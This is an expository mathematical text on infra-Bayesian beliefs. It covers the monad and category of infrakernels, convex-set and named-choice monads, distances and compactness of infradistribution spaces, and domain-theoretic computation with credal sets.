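Composing infrakernels involves beliefs about beliefs. The earlier gambler, who will toss either coin A or coin B, has a separate belief about the toss for each coin, so a belief about the coin is also a belief about which of those two beliefs applies. To value a bet on heads, the gambler must combine the two levels. The bet has a worst-case value of 0.2 for coin A and 0.5 for coin B. Murphy gives coin A its highest possible probability, 0.5, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35.

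In category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies composition, a monad is a structure that makes merging of this kind consistent. A monad of infradistributions would have three parts:

- For every space X, a space □X of beliefs over X, together with the pushforward of beliefs along functions.
- A unit, which sends each outcome x to certainty of x, the functional f ↦ f(x).
- A flattening, which sends a belief H about beliefs to the functional f ↦ H(h ↦ h(f)).

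In the flattening, h ↦ h(f) is a payoff function whose outcomes are beliefs. Its value at a belief h is the value of f under h.

### The laws

The three parts form a monad if they obey three laws. The first is that flattening the certainty of h returns h. The certainty of h assigns each payoff function F on beliefs the value F(h). Flattening it therefore assigns f the value of the function h′ ↦ h′(f) at h, which is h(f).

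By the second law, replacing each outcome x with certainty of x and then flattening also returns h. The pushforward of h along the unit assigns F the value h(x ↦ F(certainty of x)). For the same F as before, F(certainty of x) = f(x), so this value is h(x ↦ f(x)) = h(f).

The third law concerns a belief G about beliefs about beliefs. One can flatten the outer two levels first or the inner two, and the results must agree. Both orders give

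f ↦ G(H ↦ H(h ↦ h(f)))

These proofs only substitute one function into another and never use concavity. They are the same as the proofs for the continuation monad in programming, which represents a value by a function that takes the rest of the computation and returns its final result. The properties of infradistributions are needed to check that flattening produces another infradistribution. For example, each h is concave, so h(q·f + (1 − q)·f′) is at least q·h(f) + (1 − q)·h(f′). Since H is monotone and concave, the flattened functional is concave too.

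### Composing infrakernels

Let K be an infrakernel from X to Y, and M one from Y to Z. Their composite sends x to the functional

f ↦ K(x)(y ↦ M(y)(f))

which is the pushforward of K(x) along M. With a third infrakernel N from Z onwards, both ways of bracketing the composition give K(x)(y ↦ M(y)(z ↦ N(z)(f))), so composition is associative. Composing with the unit changes nothing.

The composite is again an infrakernel. Its Lipschitz constants are at most the product of the bounds for K and M. It converges pointwise because y ↦ M(y)(f) is a bounded continuous payoff function, and K(x) converges on such functions as x converges. For the third condition, the K(x) with x in a given compact set share a compact ε-almost-support D, and the M(y) with y in D share a compact ε-almost-support E. When y is in D, changing f outside E moves M(y)(f) by at most ε times the size of the change, and K(x)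 depends little on the values of M(y)(f) for y outside D.

Polish spaces and infrakernels therefore form a category, in which an infradistribution on X is an infrakernel from a one-point space to X. Every monad also has a Kleisli category, and in the one for □, a map from X to Y is a function from X to □Y. To compose K with M there, one pushes K(x) forward along M, which gives a belief about beliefs over Z, and then flattens it. The pushforward assigns a function F on □Z the value K(x)(y ↦ F(M(y))). Flattening takes F(h) = h(f) for a function f on Z, which gives K(x)(y ↦ M(y)(f)), the same formula as for infrakernels.

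### Where flattening fails

H can value h ↦ h(f) only if this function is bounded and continuous. It is continuous under the distance that the next section defines. It is unbounded, however, on the space of all infradistributions if f is negative anywhere. Suppose f(x) = −1 for some outcome x, and let

hₙ(f) = min(f(x), n·f(x)) for n = 1, 2, 3, …

Each hₙ is a homogeneous infradistribution whose measures put a mass between 1 and n on x. Its value for this f is −n.

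Some beliefs about beliefs therefore cannot be flattened. For example, if H is an ordinary probability distribution over the functionals hₙ, flattening it would give their mixture, which assigns f the value minus infinity when the average Lipschitz constant is infinite.

Flattening is also the pushforward along the map that sends each infradistribution to itself. The infradistributions in □X have no shared Lipschitz bound, so this map isn't an infrakernel on all of □X. Infrakernels still compose, but their category isn't the Kleisli category of a monad on all infradistributions.

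The obstacle disappears for 1-Lipschitz infradistributions. Since h(0) = 0, the absolute value of h(f) is then at most the largest absolute payoff. C-additive, cohomogeneous, crisp and sharp infradistributions are all 1-Lipschitz, so they avoid the obstacle too, but homogeneous ones don't, as hₙ shows. Flattening also keeps each of these five classes closed. If H and every h are C-additive, for instance, then

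H(h ↦ h(c + f)) = H(h ↦ c + h(f)) = c + H(h ↦ h(f))

Compact almost-support survives because the members of a compact set of infradistributions share compact almost-supports, another fact from the next section.

Restricting payoffs to [0, 1] also bounds h(f), but the August 2020 definition covers only compact spaces, and the space of all infradistributions in that sense isn't compact. For example, on a coin, let hₙ(f) be the nth root of f(H), the payoff on heads. As n grows, hₙ(f) approaches 1 if f(H) is positive and stays at 0 if f(H) is zero, so no subsequence converges to a continuous functional.

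Appel and Kosoy prove that pushing an infradistribution forward along an infrakernel gives an infradistribution, and that a chain of infrakernels can be combined into one. They mention the category of infrakernels only in passing and leave its theory for later. Lynch (2023), in *Is the Kleisli category of the infradistributions monad a copy-discard category?*, takes the monad as given and works with sets of probability distributions. In notes he wrote quickly and didn't edit, Appel also announced a monad of inframeasures on domains, the ordered spaces that represent data types in programming languages such as Haskell. Some of his functionals may take the value minus infinity, which removes the need for a lower bound. He wanted to let programmers define a type in terms of beliefs over itself.

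### Random choice and open choice

The crisp case arose in computer science, in the study of programs that make some choices at random and leave others open, perhaps to an unknown environment. One monad describes sets of possible outcomes and another describes probability distributions. The standard way to combine two monads is a distributive law, which here would be a uniform rule for turning a probability distribution over sets into a set of probability distributions.

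The obvious rule picks one member from each set and gives it that set's probability. Suppose a fair coin leads to the set {a, b} on heads and {c, d} on tails. The rule gives four even mixtures: a with c, a with d, b with c, and b with d. Renaming c as a and d as b turns these into certainty of a, certainty of b and, twice, an even mixture of a and b. But if the renaming comes first, both sides of the coin lead to {a, b}. The set is then certain, so the rule gives only certainty of a and certainty of b. In 2006, Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel used an argument of Gordon Plotkin's to show that no other rule succeeds either.

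Convex sets avoid the conflict, because the even mixture of a and b belongs to the set in both cases. Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli (2020), in *Presenting convex sets of probability distributions by convex semilattices and unique bases*, describe the resulting monad by equations. Write x ⊕ y for a choice that Murphy makes between x and y, and x +ₚ y for a random choice that gives x with probability p. The operation ⊕ is associative, commutative and idempotent (x ⊕ x = x), and +ₚ obeys the usual laws of weighted averages. One more equation connects them:

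(x ⊕ y) +ₚ z = (x +ₚ z) ⊕ (y +ₚ z)

An algebra that satisfies all these equations is a convex semilattice. In terms of worst-case values, ⊕ is the minimum and +ₚ is a weighted average. The connecting equation holds because averaging each of two numbers with the same third number never changes which is smaller.

The equations leave no choice about adding mixtures. Averaging x ⊕ y with itself changes nothing, so

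x ⊕ y = (x ⊕ y) +ₚ (x ⊕ y) = x ⊕ (x +ₚ y) ⊕ (y +ₚ x) ⊕ y

Murphy's options therefore include every mixture of x and y. Bonchi and colleagues prove that the equations describe the monad completely, so two expressions can be proved equal from the equations exactly when they stand for the same convex set. Their proof uses the fact that every convex set with finitely many generators has a unique smallest list of generators, namely its corner points. For the coin with a bias between 0.2 and 0.6, the list is 0.2 and 0.6. Crisp infradistributions also include sets that no finite list generates, such as a disc of distributions on three states.

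Jean Goubault-Larrecq used Walley's term "prevision" for a monotone functional on non-negative payoffs that satisfies h(af) = a·h(f). Concave previsions model hostile choices, and convex ones model helpful choices. Adding the condition h(c + f) = c + h(f) gives the crisp case. Klaus Keimel and Plotkin matched such functionals with convex sets in their work on mixed powerdomains, which are spaces that combine random and nondeterministic choice. In both theories, functionals must preserve increasing limits, whereas infradistributions have compact almost-support.

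### Extra outcomes for missing mass

These convex-set monads have no offsets, but extra outcomes can take their place. The forum discussion *Kosoy's infrabayesian monad □ is given by P+∘Δ∘(−+2)* concerns a version that adds two outcomes to X, takes probability distributions on the larger space and then takes sets of those distributions. One extra outcome ends the game with the best possible result for the agent, and the other with the worst. The essay *uncertainty in all its flavours* similarly characterises infra-Bayesian uncertainty as the minimal way to cover possibility, probability and reward.

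For payoffs between 0 and 1, an a-measure (λμ, b) becomes a distribution with mass λ on X, mass b on the best ending and mass 1 − λ − b on the worst, which requires λ + b ≤ 1. Normalisation requires λ + b ≥ 1, so λ + b must equal 1. Only cohomogeneous infradistributions can meet this condition, and the only ending with any mass is then the best one, which Appel and Kosoy call Nirvana.

One participant in the discussion favours the version with a single extra outcome, which gives the homogeneous ultracontributions of infra-Bayesian physicalism. This version is almost the same as a monad of sets of subdistributions (measures with total mass at most 1) that Matteo Mio, Ralph Sarkis and Valeria Vignudelli had studied. The main difference is that their sets have finitely many generators. The participant interprets the extra outcome as a contradiction between the agent's assumptions and its observations.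 To learn that a statement about x is true, the agent composes its belief with a kernel that keeps x if the statement holds and sends it to the contradiction otherwise. This deletes the mass outside the observed event, so in terms of losses it is the update with g = 1 before normalisation.

The participant objected to the second extra outcome because logic has no opposite of a contradiction. Another replied that one could read the two outcomes as hypotheses, the first consistent with no observations and the second with all of them, and that the algebra is the same as in the game. The first participant accepted the equivalence but still found the two-outcome version irregular.

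### Why the order of choices matters

A monad is commutative if combining two independent beliefs gives the same joint belief in either order. For ordinary probability this is Fubini's theorem, which allows one to exchange the order of integration. For Murphy's choices and random ones, it would require

(x ⊕ y) +ₚ (z ⊕ w) = (x +ₚ z) ⊕ (y +ₚ w)

On the left, Murphy chooses after seeing the random outcome, so he can choose separately in each case. On the right, he chooses first, so one choice must cover both cases. The two sides can differ, as in the earlier example of the direct product of an unknown bit and a fair coin.

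The law fails in every model of the two operations that distinguishes Murphy's choice from a fair coin toss. Set z = y, w = x and p = 1/2. On the left, both terms are x ⊕ y, so their average is x ⊕ y. On the right, both terms are the even mixture of x and y, so Murphy's choice between them is that mixture. The law would therefore require x ⊕ y to equal the even mixture of x and y.

This failure makes models harder to build from parts. In a probabilistic model, two steps that don't use each other's results can run in either order, so a diagram of which steps feed into which is enough to define the model. With convex sets, the modeller must also specify an order for unconnected steps, because changing it can change the value of a bet.

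Under a related law, a step can be deleted if its result is never used. This law holds for C-additive kernels but can fail for others, just as projecting a semidirect product may not return the original belief.

The free product treats its two variables symmetrically, and Lynch proposed using it to run infrakernels side by side. He first argued that this would give a copy-discard category, a setting where one can also copy and discard variables freely. He withdrew the claim in a correction the same day, because the free product and flattening aren't compatible in the way such a category requires. With two fair coins, for example, the value of a bet depends on when the agent combines its beliefs, even though the product is symmetric. If the agent forms its beliefs about both coins and then combines them, a bet that the coins match is worth 0, as before. If the first coin has already landed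 when the agent combines its known result with a belief about the second, the bet is worth 1/2, because only one joint distribution agrees with a known result and a fair coin.

### Naming Murphy's choices

*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) restores commutativity by recording which of Murphy's choices are the same choice. It uses small programs that can toss a fair coin or draw a ball from an urn. The balls are labelled true or false in unknown proportions, and each urn can be drawn from only once.

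Two programs each return red, green or blue. The first draws once from an urn and then tosses the coin. If the draw is true, it returns red. If the draw is false, it returns green on heads and blue on tails. The second program draws from two urns before tossing the coin, and uses the first draw on heads and the second on tails. It then chooses the color by the same rule.

In the first program, Murphy can choose certainty of red, an even mixture of green and blue, or anything between them. In the second, he can also make red and blue equally likely by making the first draw true and the second false. Yet standard rules for rearranging programs turn one into the other:

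1. Toss the coin before drawing from the urn.
2. Move the draw into both branches of the program, heads and tails.
3. Rename the result of the draw in the tails branch.
4. Add an unused draw to each branch.
5. Move both draws back out of the branches.
6. Make both draws before tossing the coin.

After the second step, the program contains two instructions to draw, and nothing shows whether they refer to the same urn. In the convex-set monad the first step is invalid, so the false conclusion doesn't follow. Under Liell-Cock and Staton's approach the first step is valid, but each urn has a name. Both instructions name urn a₁, and renaming the result doesn't change the urn, so the derivation can't introduce a second urn a₂.

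A program that uses a set A of names is a function from true/false assignments on A to probability distributions over outcomes. Murphy chooses the assignment, possibly at random. The table shows the result of each assignment for the two programs and the expected value of a bet that pays 1 on red, 2 on green and 0 on blue.

| a₁ | a₂ | One urn | Value | Two urns | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
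| True | True | Red | 1 | Red | 1 |
| True | False | Red | 1 | Half red, half blue | 0.5 |
| False | True | Half green, half blue | 1 | Half red, half green | 1.5 |
| False | False | Half green, half blue | 1 | Half green, half blue | 1 |

With one urn, the bet is worth exactly 1 whatever Murphy does. With two, its worst-case value is 0.5.

A program's grade is the set of names it uses, and the program spaces, one for each grade, form a graded monad. When one program runs after another, the two have disjoint names by default, so separate parts of a model don't share an urn by accident. Consistently renaming the urns in a program doesn't change its convex set.

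Liell-Cock and Staton relate their construction to the convex-set monad by a theorem about composition. Let R turn a named program into its convex set of distributions. For any program f followed by a program g,

R(g after f) ⊆ R(g) after R(f)

In the example, let f be the coin toss and let g be the rest of the one-urn program, with the draw from a₁ in each branch. Composing the named programs before converting to convex sets gives the smaller set, and the bet is worth 1. Converting each program first loses the information that both branches use the same urn, so the composition gives the larger set of the two-urn program and the guaranteed value falls to 0.5.

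They also prove that their notion of equality between programs is maximal. Treating any more programs as equal would either identify different convex sets or break the rules of composition. Convex sets alone aren't enough to distinguish programs. For example, a draw from a₁ and a draw from a₂ each leave a true/false value wholly unknown, so they have the same convex set. But two draws from a₁ always match, while Murphy can make a draw from a₁ differ from a draw from a₂.

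The construction covers finite sets of outcomes and has no scales or offsets, so it replaces only part of the crisp theory. It also draws from each urn only once, so it does not cover learning an urn's contents from repeated draws.

### Infra-Bayesian logic

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023) develops Kosoy's idea of a formal language for infra-Bayesian beliefs. Its semantics requires the kernels and products of this section, along with union and intersection as logical operations. These operations must be maps in a single category to be composed with each other and with kernels.

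The main difficulty is that some of the necessary maps, such as intersection, aren't continuous. Suppose one homogeneous ultracontribution represents certainty that a number is 0, and another represents certainty that it is 1/n. Their intersection contains only the zero measure because the two beliefs contradict each other. As n grows, the second belief approaches the first, but the intersection remains the zero measure instead of approaching certainty of 0. The article describes several candidate categories for getting around the lack of continuity and reports that none of them works.

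## Distances, topologies and compactness

We need a notion of distance between infradistributions to say that an operation on beliefs is continuous or that one belief approaches another. Appel and Kosoy consider two such distances. Both compare the values that infradistributions h and h′ give to the same payoff function f, but only the second accounts for the distances between outcomes.

### Two distances

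Write ‖f‖ for the size of f, its largest absolute payoff, and L(f) for its Lipschitz constant. The first distance divides the difference in value by the size of f:

sup over f of |h(f) − h′(f)| / ‖f‖

For probability distributions this is the total variation distance. It comes out twice as large as in the first section's definition, because payoffs here can range from −1 to 1. The second is the infra-Kantorovich–Rubinstein (IKR) distance:

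sup over f of |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, L(f), ‖f‖)

where f runs over the bounded functions that have a Lipschitz constant. A steep function therefore counts for less.

| Two beliefs | Total variation | IKR |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of 0, certainty of 1/n | 2 | 1/n |
| Any point of the grid 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1; any point of [0, 1] | 2 | 1/(2n) |
| Coin with bias in [0.2, 0.6], coin with bias in [0.4, 0.9] | 0.6 | 0.3 |

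In the first row, a function that is 1 at 0 and −1 at 1/n gives a total variation distance of 2, however close the two points are. The IKR distance is at most 1/n, because f(0) and f(1/n) differ by at most L(f)/n, and f(x) = x attains this bound on [0, 1]. The second row compares two sharp beliefs. Every number in [0, 1] lies within 1/(2n) of the grid, so confining Murphy to the grid raises the worst payoff by at most L(f)/(2n). In the third row, heads and tails are 1 apart, and the upper ends of the two intervals differ by 0.3.

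For probability distributions, the IKR distance equals the Kantorovich–Rubinstein (KR) distance, which uses only functions with ‖f‖ and L(f) at most 1. Including larger functions doesn't change the distance, since multiplying f by a constant multiplies its expected value under each distribution by the same constant. Expected values under infradistributions don't generally scale this way, and two infradistributions can agree on every small function but disagree on large ones. The supremum therefore has to include functions of every size.

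### Distance between the sets

By duality, one can also compare the sets H and H′. Let the distance between two a-measures (m, b) and (m′, b′) be

KR(m, m′) + |b − b′|

The Hausdorff distance between H and H′ is then the smallest r such that, for every s > r, each member of either set is within s of some member of the other. Appel and Kosoy prove that the IKR distance is within constant factors of the Hausdorff distance. With the distance between a-measures given above, the two distances are equal.

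Suppose the Hausdorff distance is r, and let s = max(1, L(f), ‖f‖). Replacing an a-measure (m, b) in one set by a nearby (m′, b′) in the other changes m(f) by at most s·KR(m, m′) and the offset by |b − b′|. Since s is at least 1, the value of f changes by at most s·r, up to an arbitrarily small error. So h(f) and h′(f) also differ by at most s·r, and the IKR distance is at most r. The formula includes the 1 so that this bound covers the change in offset.

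Conversely, suppose that some (m₀, b₀) in H is more than r away from every member of H′. The Hahn–Banach theorem separates H′ from the ball of radius r around (m₀, b₀) by a linear map of the form m(f) + c·b, where f is bounded and Lipschitz. Upper completeness rules out a negative c. If c is positive, dividing by it gives a function f with

h′(f) ≥ m₀(f) + b₀ + r·max(1, L(f), ‖f‖) ≥ h(f) + r·max(1, L(f), ‖f‖)

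so the IKR distance is at least r. If c = 0, multiplying f by ever larger numbers gives the same bound in the limit, as in the proof of the duality theorem.

### The space of infradistributions

Appel and Kosoy prove that □X, the space of infradistributions on X, is complete under the IKR distance if the distance on X is complete. Suppose hₙ is a Cauchy sequence with corresponding sets Hₙ, and let H be the set of limits of sequences that take one a-measure from each Hₙ. Then H is closed, convex and upper complete, and the Hausdorff distance from Hₙ to H goes to 0. For every ε, the measures in H lie within ε of a compact set, so H has projected compactness. Each Hₙ has a member with b = 0, and some subsequence of these members converges to a member of H with b = 0. By the same reasoning, H also has a member with λ + b = 1, so H is normalised.

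□X also has a countable dense subset, built from finite lists of a-measures with rational offsets and rational masses at finitely many points of a countable dense subset of X. So □X is a Polish space whenever X is, and one can define infradistributions over infradistributions, as flattening requires.

Changing the distance on X changes the IKR distance, because different functions become Lipschitz. On [0, 1], certainty of 0 and certainty of 1/n are 1/n apart if the distance between x and y is |x − y|, but 1/√n apart if it is |√x − √y|. Both go to 0 as n grows. Appel and Kosoy prove that a sequence that converges under one complete distance on X converges under every other complete distance with the same topology. This is because all the measures in a convergent sequence of sets, and in its limit, lie in one compact set. If two distances on a compact set have the same convergent sequences,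 then for every ε there is a δ such that measures within δ of each other under one distance are within ε under the other, so Hausdorff convergence under one implies Hausdorff convergence under the other.

### Open sets described without a distance

Because the topology doesn't depend on the distance, Appel and Kosoy looked for a description that uses only open sets. The Vietoris topology provides one for non-empty compact sets. For any finitely many open sets O₁, …, Oₖ, the non-empty compact sets that lie inside their union and meet every Oᵢ form a basic open set. Every open set in the Vietoris topology is a union of these basic open sets.

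Sets of a-measures are not compact, because upper completion lets offsets rise without limit. Appel and Kosoy therefore make three changes. Each Oᵢ is an open set of a-measures with bounded offsets. A set H must lie inside the upper completion of the union of the Oᵢ, and it must intersect every Oᵢ itself. The closure of the set of measures in H must lie inside the set of measures that appear in the Oᵢ.

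An example shows why the last change is necessary. In H, let Murphy choose any chance of tails q below 1, with an offset of q/(1 − q). Let O contain the a-measures whose mass on tails and offset are both below 1. Every a-measure in H lies in the upper completion of O. Now add certainty of tails with offset n to H, together with the resulting mixtures. The new set is within 2/(n + 1) of H, because the mixtures only matter when q is above (n − 1)/(n + 1). But it does not lie in the upper completion of O for any n. Without the third condition, H would therefore belong to a supposedly open set that excludes beliefs arbitrarily close to H. The condition excludes H from this basic set, because certainty of tails is in the closure of H's measures but not in O.

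*Infra-Bayesian Logic* avoids these complications because its homogeneous ultracontributions are compact sets without offsets. The ordinary Vietoris topology suffices there, and the space of homogeneous ultracontributions on X is a compact Polish space if X is.

### When every value converges but the beliefs do not

If hₙ converges to h in the IKR distance, then hₙ(f) converges to h(f) for every bounded continuous f. This is immediate when f is Lipschitz. The result extends to other f because the hₙ share compact almost-supports, and Lipschitz functions can approximate f as closely as we like on a compact set. The map h ↦ h(f) is therefore continuous. The flattening of beliefs about beliefs relies on this continuity.

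For probability distributions the converse holds too, but it fails for infradistributions. Take two outcomes, 0 and 1, at distance 1, and let

hₙ(f) = min(f(0), f(1) + n) and h(f) = f(0)

For any fixed f, hₙ(f) = f(0) once the offset n exceeds f(0) − f(1), so hₙ(f) converges to h(f). But for t > 1, the payoff function (tn, 0) has value n under hₙ and tn under h. Its size and Lipschitz constant are both tn, so the IKR distance is at least (t − 1)/t. This bound approaches 1 as t grows, and the distance is exactly 1 for every n.

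As a set, Hₙ always contains the point mass on outcome 1, with an offset of n. The nearest measure in H is the point mass on outcome 0, at KR distance 1. Raising the offset makes the extra option irrelevant for moderate stakes, but it doesn't bring its measure any closer to those in H.

Appel and Kosoy control such options with a condition called b-uniformity. Given an infradistribution H and a cutoff b* ≥ 1, discarding every measure whose smallest offset exceeds b* leaves another infradistribution, which comes arbitrarily close to H as b* rises. By projected compactness, for any ε > 0 there are finitely many measures in H such that every measure in H is within ε of one of them. If b* is at least as large as all their smallest offsets, these measures remain. Any discarded a-measure is then within ε of one that remains, since upper completion lets us raise the remaining measure's offset to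 match.

A family of infradistributions is b-uniform if, for every ε, there is one cutoff b* for which every member is within ε of its truncated version. The sequence hₙ is not b-uniform. In hₙ, Murphy can give outcome 1 probability q with offset qn, so when n > b*, truncation keeps only the options with q ≤ b*/n. The distance between hₙ and its truncated version is then 1 − b*/n, which approaches 1 as n grows.

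### Compact families

A family is precompact if every sequence in it has a convergent subsequence, even if the limit lies outside the family. Appel and Kosoy prove that a family of infradistributions is precompact exactly when it meets three conditions, each of which rules out one way of escaping to infinity.

| Condition | What could otherwise escape | Example of an escaping sequence |
|---|---|---|
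| Shared bound on Lipschitz constants | The total mass λ | min(f(0), n·f(1)) |
| Shared compact ε-almost-supports | The location of the mass | f(n), certainty of the whole number n |
| b-uniformity | The offset b | min(f(0), f(1) + n) |

Suppose a sequence meets all three conditions. The first two ensure that all its measures lie in a single compact set. For any cutoff b*, the a-measures with offsets up to b* then also lie in a compact set, and the closed subsets of a compact metric space form a compact space under the Hausdorff distance. Some subsequence therefore has truncations that converge for every whole-number cutoff. By b-uniformity, the truncation errors are small for all members at once, so the members of the subsequence also get arbitrarily close to one another. The subsequence then converges because the space is complete. Conversely, a precompact family meets the three conditions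 because any finite set of infradistributions does, and every member of the family is within any chosen distance of one of finitely many of them.

For probability distributions, the masses are all 1 and the offsets are all 0, so only the second condition needs checking. The result is then Prokhorov's theorem, a standard compactness test in probability theory.

If X is compact, the second condition always holds. Appel and Kosoy deduce that the cohomogeneous, crisp and sharp infradistributions on X each form a compact space. The minimal points of these infradistributions have λ ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1, so their masses and offsets are bounded. Limits also keep the type. The cohomogeneous and crisp laws are equations between values of h, and these values converge. In the sharp case, the compact sets of outcomes have a convergent subsequence, along which the minima over them also converge. The homogeneous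 infradistributions do not form a compact space even on two outcomes, because their masses have no upper bound. Neither do the C-additive or 1-Lipschitz ones, because their offsets have no upper bound. For example, the functional min(f(0), f(1) + n) belongs to both types however large n is.

### Infrakernels as continuous maps

The definition of an infrakernel K requires a shared Lipschitz bound, pointwise convergence, and shared compact almost-supports over any compact set of inputs. These conditions resemble the properties just proved for convergent sequences. Appel and Kosoy show that a map K from X to □Y is bounded and continuous under the IKR distance if and only if it is an infrakernel and the beliefs K(x) are b-uniform over every compact set of inputs.

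The extra requirement excludes some infrakernels. Let the inputs be 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, with K(0)(f) = f(0) and K(1/n)(f) = min(f(0), f(1) + n). K meets all three conditions for an infrakernel, but K(1/n) stays at distance 1 from K(0). An infrakernel is b-uniform if the offsets of its minimal points have a common upper limit, and Appel and Kosoy thought it reasonable to add b-uniformity to the definition.

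Appel later found that a change to the distance made this unnecessary. His revised distance replaces ‖f‖ by its square:

sup over f of |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, L(f), ‖f‖²)

Any power above 1 would work. For n ≥ 2, the distance between min(f(0), f(1) + n) and f(0) is now only 1/n. The two differ only when f has size above n/2, and the scaled difference is largest at f = (n, −n), where it equals n/n² = 1/n.

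The revised distance belongs to a theory in which functionals have Lipschitz constant at most 1 and a compact almost-support may depend on the size of the payoffs. Appel characterises convergence in this theory using payoff functions that change along with the beliefs. Say that fₙ converges strictly to f if all the fₙ lie between two fixed bounds and converge to f uniformly on every compact set. Leaving aside infinite values, hₙ converges to h exactly when hₙ(fₙ) converges to h(f) for every sequence fₙ that converges strictly to f. The payoffs (2n, 0) don't rule out convergence, because they have no common bound.

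Under the new topology the space is Polish, and it is compact whenever X is. The C-additive infradistributions on a compact space are therefore compact too, because limits preserve their defining laws. A bounded map K is continuous exactly when it has pointwise convergence and shared almost-supports of the weaker kind; no condition on offsets is needed. Appel regards these results as replacing his and Kosoy's earlier account of the topology, but he published only the statements and offered the 115 pages of proofs on request. He could prove that the space remains Polish for cohomogeneous functionals when payoffs are restricted to [0, 1], but was unsure whether this holds in general.

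### Beliefs as partial information

A distance treats two beliefs symmetrically. Domain theory starts instead from the information order. Its basic object, a domain, is a partially ordered set of pieces of information with three properties:

1. Every directed set has a least upper bound. A set is directed if any two of its members have an upper bound within it, so its pieces of information are consistent with one another.
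2. There is a least element, representing no information.
3. Every element is the least upper bound of its approximants. An element x approximates y if every directed set whose least upper bound is at or above y already contains something at or above x.

Infinite bit strings are a standard example. After four steps, a program that prints one bit at a time has produced a finite string such as 0110, and the later bits are still open. The finite strings form a binary tree with the empty string at its root, and the infinite strings are the limits of its branches. Every infinite string is the least upper bound of its finite prefixes.

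The open sets of the Scott topology on such an order are the upward-closed sets that contain a member of every directed set whose supremum they contain. A finite amount of information can therefore confirm that a point belongs to an open set. On the real numbers, the open sets are the empty set, the whole line and the half-lines (r, ∞). On beliefs, the condition h(f) > r defines an open set. A program that computes ever tighter outer bounds on H obtains ever higher lower bounds on h(f), and it can stop once one of them exceeds r. It may never be able to confirm that h(f) ≤ r.

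In Appel's revised theory, the Scott topology amounts to half of the topology given by his distance. It comes from an asymmetric distance, which counts only how far one belief's expectations fall below another's. For example, expectations for a coin with bias in [0.2, 0.6] fall up to 0.2 below those for a coin with bias in [0.4, 0.5], but the reverse never happens, because the narrower range contains more information.

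Kernels that are continuous in this weaker sense can give Murphy extra options at a limit but can't remove any. Let K(x) be certainty of heads for x > 0, and let K(0) leave the coin wholly unknown. The value of a bet f may then drop at x = 0 from f(H) to min(f(H), f(T)), but Scott continuity rules out an upward jump at a limit. It also removes the failure of intersection described in *Infra-Bayesian Logic*. The intersection of certainty of 0 and certainty of 1/n is a contradiction, which is at the top of the information order. Every Scott-open set that contains certainty of 0 contains everything above it, including the contradiction, so a sequence of contradictions converges to certainty of 0. Scott continuity alone doesn't provide the category sought in that article.

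### Types that contain beliefs about themselves

Appel used domains to find out whether a programming language such as Haskell could represent infra-Bayesian beliefs. He did not know Haskell, so he used compatibility with domain theory as a proxy. He concluded that the beliefs over a suitable domain form another domain in a class that computers might feasibly handle. Each domain in this class has a countable list of approximants, and any set of its elements with an upper bound has a least upper bound.

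This matters because domain theorists can solve equations in which a type appears in its own definition. One example is D ≅ D + D, where D + D is two copies of D with a new least element below both. They solve it by starting with a single point and substituting repeatedly. The first substitution gives a root with two branches, the second gives a tree with four leaves, and the limit is the domain of infinite bit strings. Appel's result would allow "beliefs over D" to appear in such an equation. One could then define, for example, a type of agent whose data include beliefs about agents of the same type.

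The change of setting also requires a wider class of payoff functions. On [0, 1], the continuous functions min(1, nx) increase with n to a function that is 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else. This limit is discontinuous, so the continuous functions lack some of the least upper bounds that a domain needs. But the limit is lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point may be below the values nearby but does not jump above them. Diffractor (2021) proves in *Infra-Domain proofs 1* that on a metrizable space, the limit of an increasing sequence of lower-semicontinuous functions that are bounded below is also lower semicontinuous and bounded below.

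### Computing with credal sets

Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026) develop the order-theoretic approach for credal sets in more detail in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*. They order the compact credal sets on a compact metric space by reverse inclusion, the information order. The convex ones have a basis of polytopes (convex sets with finitely many corners), and every compact convex credal set is the intersection of the polytopes that approximate it from outside.

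A program can therefore replace a set that has infinitely many corners with a polytope around it and check only the polytope's corners. Suppose Murphy can choose any distribution in a disc inside the triangle of distributions on three states. A regular octagon around the disc gives a lower bound on every bet's worst-case value. This bound overstates the gap between the bet's value at the centre of the disc and its true worst case by at most 8.2%, or 0.12% with a regular 64-sided polygon.

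Edalat and colleagues also allow imprecise events. They describe an event by two disjoint open sets, O₁ for outcomes definitely in the event and O₂ for outcomes definitely outside it. A credal set K then gives the event the interval

[min of σ(O₁), 1 − min of σ(O₂)]

where σ runs over K. They prove that the map from K and the event to this interval is Scott continuous. More information about either one can only narrow the interval, and successive approximations converge to the right answer.

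The example for conditional probability is a sensor that measures a number x, uniformly distributed on [0, 1]. A high reading is certain if x is above 0.6, impossible if x is between 0.1 and 0.6, and of unknown status below 0.1 because of a possible fault. The number x is definitely critical between 0.8 and 0.85 and definitely not critical below 0.7 or above 0.95. After a high reading, the lower bound on the probability that x is critical is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The upper bound is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7, which is valid but not the best possible. The faulty region lies wholly outside the critical range, so the highest probability that any choice of precise events gives is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625.

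Along with the formula, Edalat and colleagues give rules for deriving such bounds from rational numbers. For example, if a program has computed that the definite overlap has probability above 0.049 and the excluded region above 0.49, the rules give a conditional probability above 0.049/0.51 ≈ 0.096. They prove that the rules are sound and complete, so every derived bound is correct and the derived bounds come arbitrarily close to the ends of the interval. An earlier work in the same tradition, *A domain-theoretic framework for conditional probability and Bayesian updating in programming* (2025), shows that conditional probabilities are computable if the domain is effectively given, which roughly means that a program can list its basic elements and the relations between them.

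When the inputs to Bayes' rule are ranges, their endpoints are enough to find the range of the posterior probability, because the posterior rises with the prior and with the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and falls with the chance of the evidence if it is false. In one example, a disease has a prevalence of 1% to 5%, and a test detects it 85% to 95% of the time and gives false positives 1% to 10% of the time. After a positive test, the probability of disease lies between 7.9% and 83.3%. The midpoints of the input ranges give 33.6%.

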